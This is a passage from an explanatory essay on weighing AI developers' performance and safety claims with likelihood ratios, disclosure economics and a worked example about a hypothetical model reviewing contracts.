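### Checks that share a source

Multiplying ratios works only if the checks are independent. If a second tester with the same accuracy collected new programs and also confirmed Halden's claim, the probability would rise from 92% to 99%. But suppose both testers worked from a log that Halden supplied. If the claim is false but the first tester confirmed it, the log is probably misleading, and the second tester will probably confirm the claim too. If the second check would pass 90% of the true claims that passed the first, and 80% of the false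 ones, its ratio is only 1.1, and the probability rises from 92% to 93%.

A reader can ask which mistakes the second check could have caught that the first could not. A tester who uses different questions and runs the model on a different machine can catch several kinds.

### Choosing the numbers

Nobody can measure these probabilities exactly. An outsider who is unsure whether to give Halden's announcement a ratio of 2 or 5 can try both, which gives 46% and 68%. If the decision would be the same at either figure, the outsider doesn't need to settle on a ratio.

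The prior matters most when there is little evidence. After the announcement alone, a sceptic who started at 10% would be at 25%, and an optimist who started at 50% would be at 75%. After the independent check, the sceptic would be at 75% and the optimist at 96%.

Earlier results are a good basis for the prior. If Halden's last three models scored 60%, 65% and 70% on a test, a claim of 76% needs less evidence than a claim of 95%. Past claims suggest starting with more confidence in a reported score than in the stated test conditions, although the well-known cases are not a random sample.

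### What silence means

Developers also leave things out, and a reader has to decide what an omission means. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a monopolist who sells boxes that each contain 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and cannot lie, but may leave a box unlabelled or state only a minimum. Grossman argues that a buyer should expect an unlabelled box to be empty and a box labelled "at least six apples" to contain exactly six, because a seller with more apples in the box would have said so and charged more.

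To see why, suppose the numbers are evenly spread and buyers at first assume an unlabelled box holds 50 apples, the average. Every seller with more than 50 will then add a label. The remaining unlabelled boxes hold 25 on average, so sellers with more than 25 add labels too. This continues until only the empty boxes are unlabelled. Economists call this unraveling. Milgrom reaches the same result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot misreport them, provided the buyer can tell when something is missing.

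This reasoning applies to some omissions in AI announcements. If Halden has published its first-attempt score on a public test for five models in a row and leaves it out for the sixth, the score is probably disappointing. Halden almost certainly has the score and could publish it with very little effort, and outsiders could eventually check it.

The argument applies only to facts that somebody can verify. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which is too vague to check. Readers learn little if Halden doesn't call Rook "the most capable model ever", because a developer with a weak model could have made the same claim.

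### When silence is not such bad news

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind full disclosure and reviews what happens when some of them fail. One is that disclosure is free, but an AI developer may have to pay for outside testing or reveal something useful to competitors.

Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect, and disclosure costs 10. If every developer with quality below some level x stays silent, silent developers have an average quality of x / 2, so that is what buyers pay them. A developer at exactly x must do equally well either way:

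x − 10 = x / 2, so x = 20

Developers with a quality below 20 stay silent, and buyers should expect a quality of 10 from them. A developer at 15 would be left with 5 after paying for disclosure, so it prefers to stay silent and receive 10. Silence still lowers the quality buyers should expect, but it no longer implies the worst possible result.

If disclosure lowers a developer's payoff by 50 or more, no developer gains by disclosing, and an outsider can infer nothing about quality from silence. Inferring weakness from silence can also fail if the best results are the most damaging to reveal, because competitors learn more from them. Suppose a developer that discloses loses 60% of the value of its quality. Even a developer at 100 would keep only 40, less than the 50 it would receive if everyone stayed silent. An outsider who treated silence as a sign of weakness would then underestimate the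 strongest developers.

Another assumption is that the audience knows the seller has the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would affect their company's share price but not its future earnings. His explanation was that investors may not know whether the manager has anything to disclose.

The same arithmetic shows how much untested developers help others hide poor results. Suppose disclosure is now free, but only 50 of 100 developers have tested their models. The 50 that have not tested have nothing to report, and their average quality is 50. Among the others, those below about 41 hide their results. There are about 21 of them, and their average quality is about 21. The average across all 71 silent developers is then about 41, so a developer with a result below that does better by staying silent.

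| Situation | Developers with a result who hide it | Average quality of all silent developers |
|---|---|---|
| Free disclosure, and everyone has a result | None above 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure costs 10 | Below 20 | 10 |
| Disclosure costs 30 | Below 60 | 30 |
| Free disclosure, and 90% have a result | Below 24 | 24 |
| Free disclosure, and 50% have a result | Below 41 | 41 |

Public registration of tests would therefore make a developer's silence about its results more informative. If readers know that Halden ran a test in March, they won't mistake its silence for that of a developer that never ran one.

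Developers may have other reasons not to publish results. Dranove and Jin describe research suggesting that a seller with a good result may fear having to publish a worse one next time. They also note that disclosure can reduce demand for a whole industry, which helps explain why no cigarette maker wanted to discuss long-term harm, even if its own brand was less harmful. An AI developer whose model is safer than its competitors' might hesitate to publish a danger score for the same reason. A duty to publish can also discourage testing, because a company that doesn't test for a problem has no result to report.

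A developer may have more results than readers can absorb. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the seller's facts, so the seller reports the most favourable ones and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. If Halden ran 12 comparable tests and publishes only gains of 20, 14 and 9 points, a reader should assume that Rook gained at most 9 points on each of the other tests.

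### Do people read silence correctly?

In the theory, a seller discloses because the audience is suspicious. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in laboratory experiments where a sender with private information chose whether to reveal it, and a receiver then responded. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when a sender stayed silent, unless they got repeated feedback.

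The senders seemed to understand this. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Participants in a simple game may behave differently from investors or journalists with time to investigate. But readers of AI announcements rarely get feedback that might correct their mistakes, because they often never learn what a developer left out.

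An omission can have a likelihood ratio like any other evidence. Suppose a reader thinks Halden was equally likely to have allowed one attempt per program or many. If Halden would leave out the number of attempts 40% of the time when it allowed one and 80% of the time when it allowed many, the omission has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of many attempts. That raises the probability of many attempts from 50% to 67%.

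### Incentives and admissions

To estimate a likelihood ratio, a reader has to consider what the developer would say if the claim were false. That depends on what the developer would gain or lose by making a false statement. Developers have commercial reasons to exaggerate a programming score, but may prefer a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, because a high one could require them to add safeguards or delay a release.

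Suppose a reader thinks Rook is equally likely to be above or below a danger threshold in Halden's safety policy. The reader also expects Halden to report the result correctly 95% of the time if Rook is below the threshold, but only 40% of the time if Rook is above it, because of wishful thinking or pressure to release the model. A report that Rook is below the threshold is then 95 / 60, or about 1.6, times as likely if true as if false, and raises the reader's confidence that Rook is below it from 50% to 61%. A report that Rook is above the threshold is 40 / 5, or 8, times as likely if true as if false, and raises the reader's confidence that Rook is above it from 50% to 89%.

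The second report is an admission against interest, a statement that harms whoever makes it. It deserves more weight because few developers would invent it. But the reader has to be sure that the statement is harmful. A developer that calls its model too dangerous to release admits a risk but also advertises the model's power. It has much less to gain from disclosing that some test questions leaked into the training data. Even then, the admission is evidence only of the fault it discloses, and a developer might concede a small fault to make a larger claim more believable.

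Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. Dranove and Jin cite research by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, who argue that audiences discount a biased adviser's advice too little, and that disclosing the bias may make the adviser feel freer to exaggerate. If Halden discloses that it paid its tester, readers still have to adjust for the possible bias themselves. If they think a paid tester would pass 40% of false claims instead of 10%, the check's likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 2.25, and it raises a probability of 56% to only 74%.

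A good record is a reason to believe an evaluator's claim, but an evaluator could report honestly for years and then exploit that reputation when a false report became valuable enough. A good record is therefore weaker evidence when an unusual amount of money depends on one result.

Developers can make their claims more credible by agreeing to lose money if the claims are wrong. Grossman also points out that when a product's quality is too difficult to describe or verify, the seller can still offer a warranty against breakdown. Suppose Halden charges $100 for each repair, spends $30 on computing and refunds the customer if the repair fails. It makes an average of $60 per repair if Rook succeeds 90% of the time, but loses an average of $10 if Rook succeeds 20% of the time. A developer with such a poor model would be unlikely to offer refunds unless it was willing to lose money to attract customers.

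### Questions to ask about any claim

1. What exactly would have to be true? Restate the claim so that a test could contradict it, and separate correctness, attribution, conditions and generality.
2. How likely was each part before the announcement, given earlier models and similar claims?
3. Would the developer have said the same thing if it were false? Consider what it stood to gain or lose.
4. Who else has checked, and what did they use that the developer had not supplied?
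5. What is missing that the developer must know and could cheaply publish?
6. Which further piece of evidence would change the estimate most, and is it worth the cost?

Suppose Halden now announces that Rook "reviews contracts better than experienced lawyers". Halden's staff planted 500 errors in 250 contracts. Rook found 455 of them (91%), and a group of lawyers found 390 (78%). A law firm hired by Halden confirmed the count. In the announcement, Halden doesn't say how many times Rook read each contract or how often it flagged a clause that was fine, but does admit that Rook did badly on handwritten amendments.

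Correctness means that the count of 455 errors is right, and attribution means that Rook found them. As for the conditions, a reader would assume that Rook read each contract once and had no human help. Generality requires Rook to be better than lawyers at ordinary contract review, which includes leaving sound clauses alone.

Halden's previous model found 80% of the errors in a similar public test, so 91% is plausible. A reader might give the count an 80% chance of being right. The law firm's check is useful, but Halden paid for it and supplied the answer key, so the reader gives it a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises the probability that the count is right to 95%. The check covered only the count, but the reader has no particular reason to doubt the attribution and puts that at 95% too.

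Before noticing the omissions, the reader thought there was a two in three chance that Rook had read each contract only once. Halden would be about twice as likely to leave out the number of readings if there had been several, so that chance falls to about one in two.

The missing number of false alarms matters more, because a program that flagged every clause would find all 500 errors and be useless. Halden must have Rook's full list of flagged clauses, and a competitor would learn almost nothing from the number of false alarms. If a reader starts with a 50% chance that the number is low, and thinks Halden would omit it 20% of the time if it were low and 80% of the time if it were high, the omission reduces that chance to 20%. The claim that Rook is a good reviewer in general can't be more likely than that, because a good reviewer must raise few false alarms.

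The headline is true only if all four parts are true. If each estimate assumes that the earlier parts hold, the reader can multiply the estimates to get 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 0.09. The reader can be 90% confident that Rook found 455 planted errors, but should give the headline at most a 9% chance of being true. The admission about handwritten amendments is probably true, because Halden gained little by making it.

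A law firm interested in Rook should first ask Halden for the number of false alarms and readings. It could then have Rook and its own lawyers each read the same 50 new contracts once, and ask someone who doesn't know which reviews are Rook's to mark them. If the trial would cost $5,000 and a reviewer that matched the headline claim would save the firm $200,000, even a 9% chance of that saving is worth $18,000 on average. The trial is therefore worth paying for, although the firm doesn't yet have good reason to rely on Rook.
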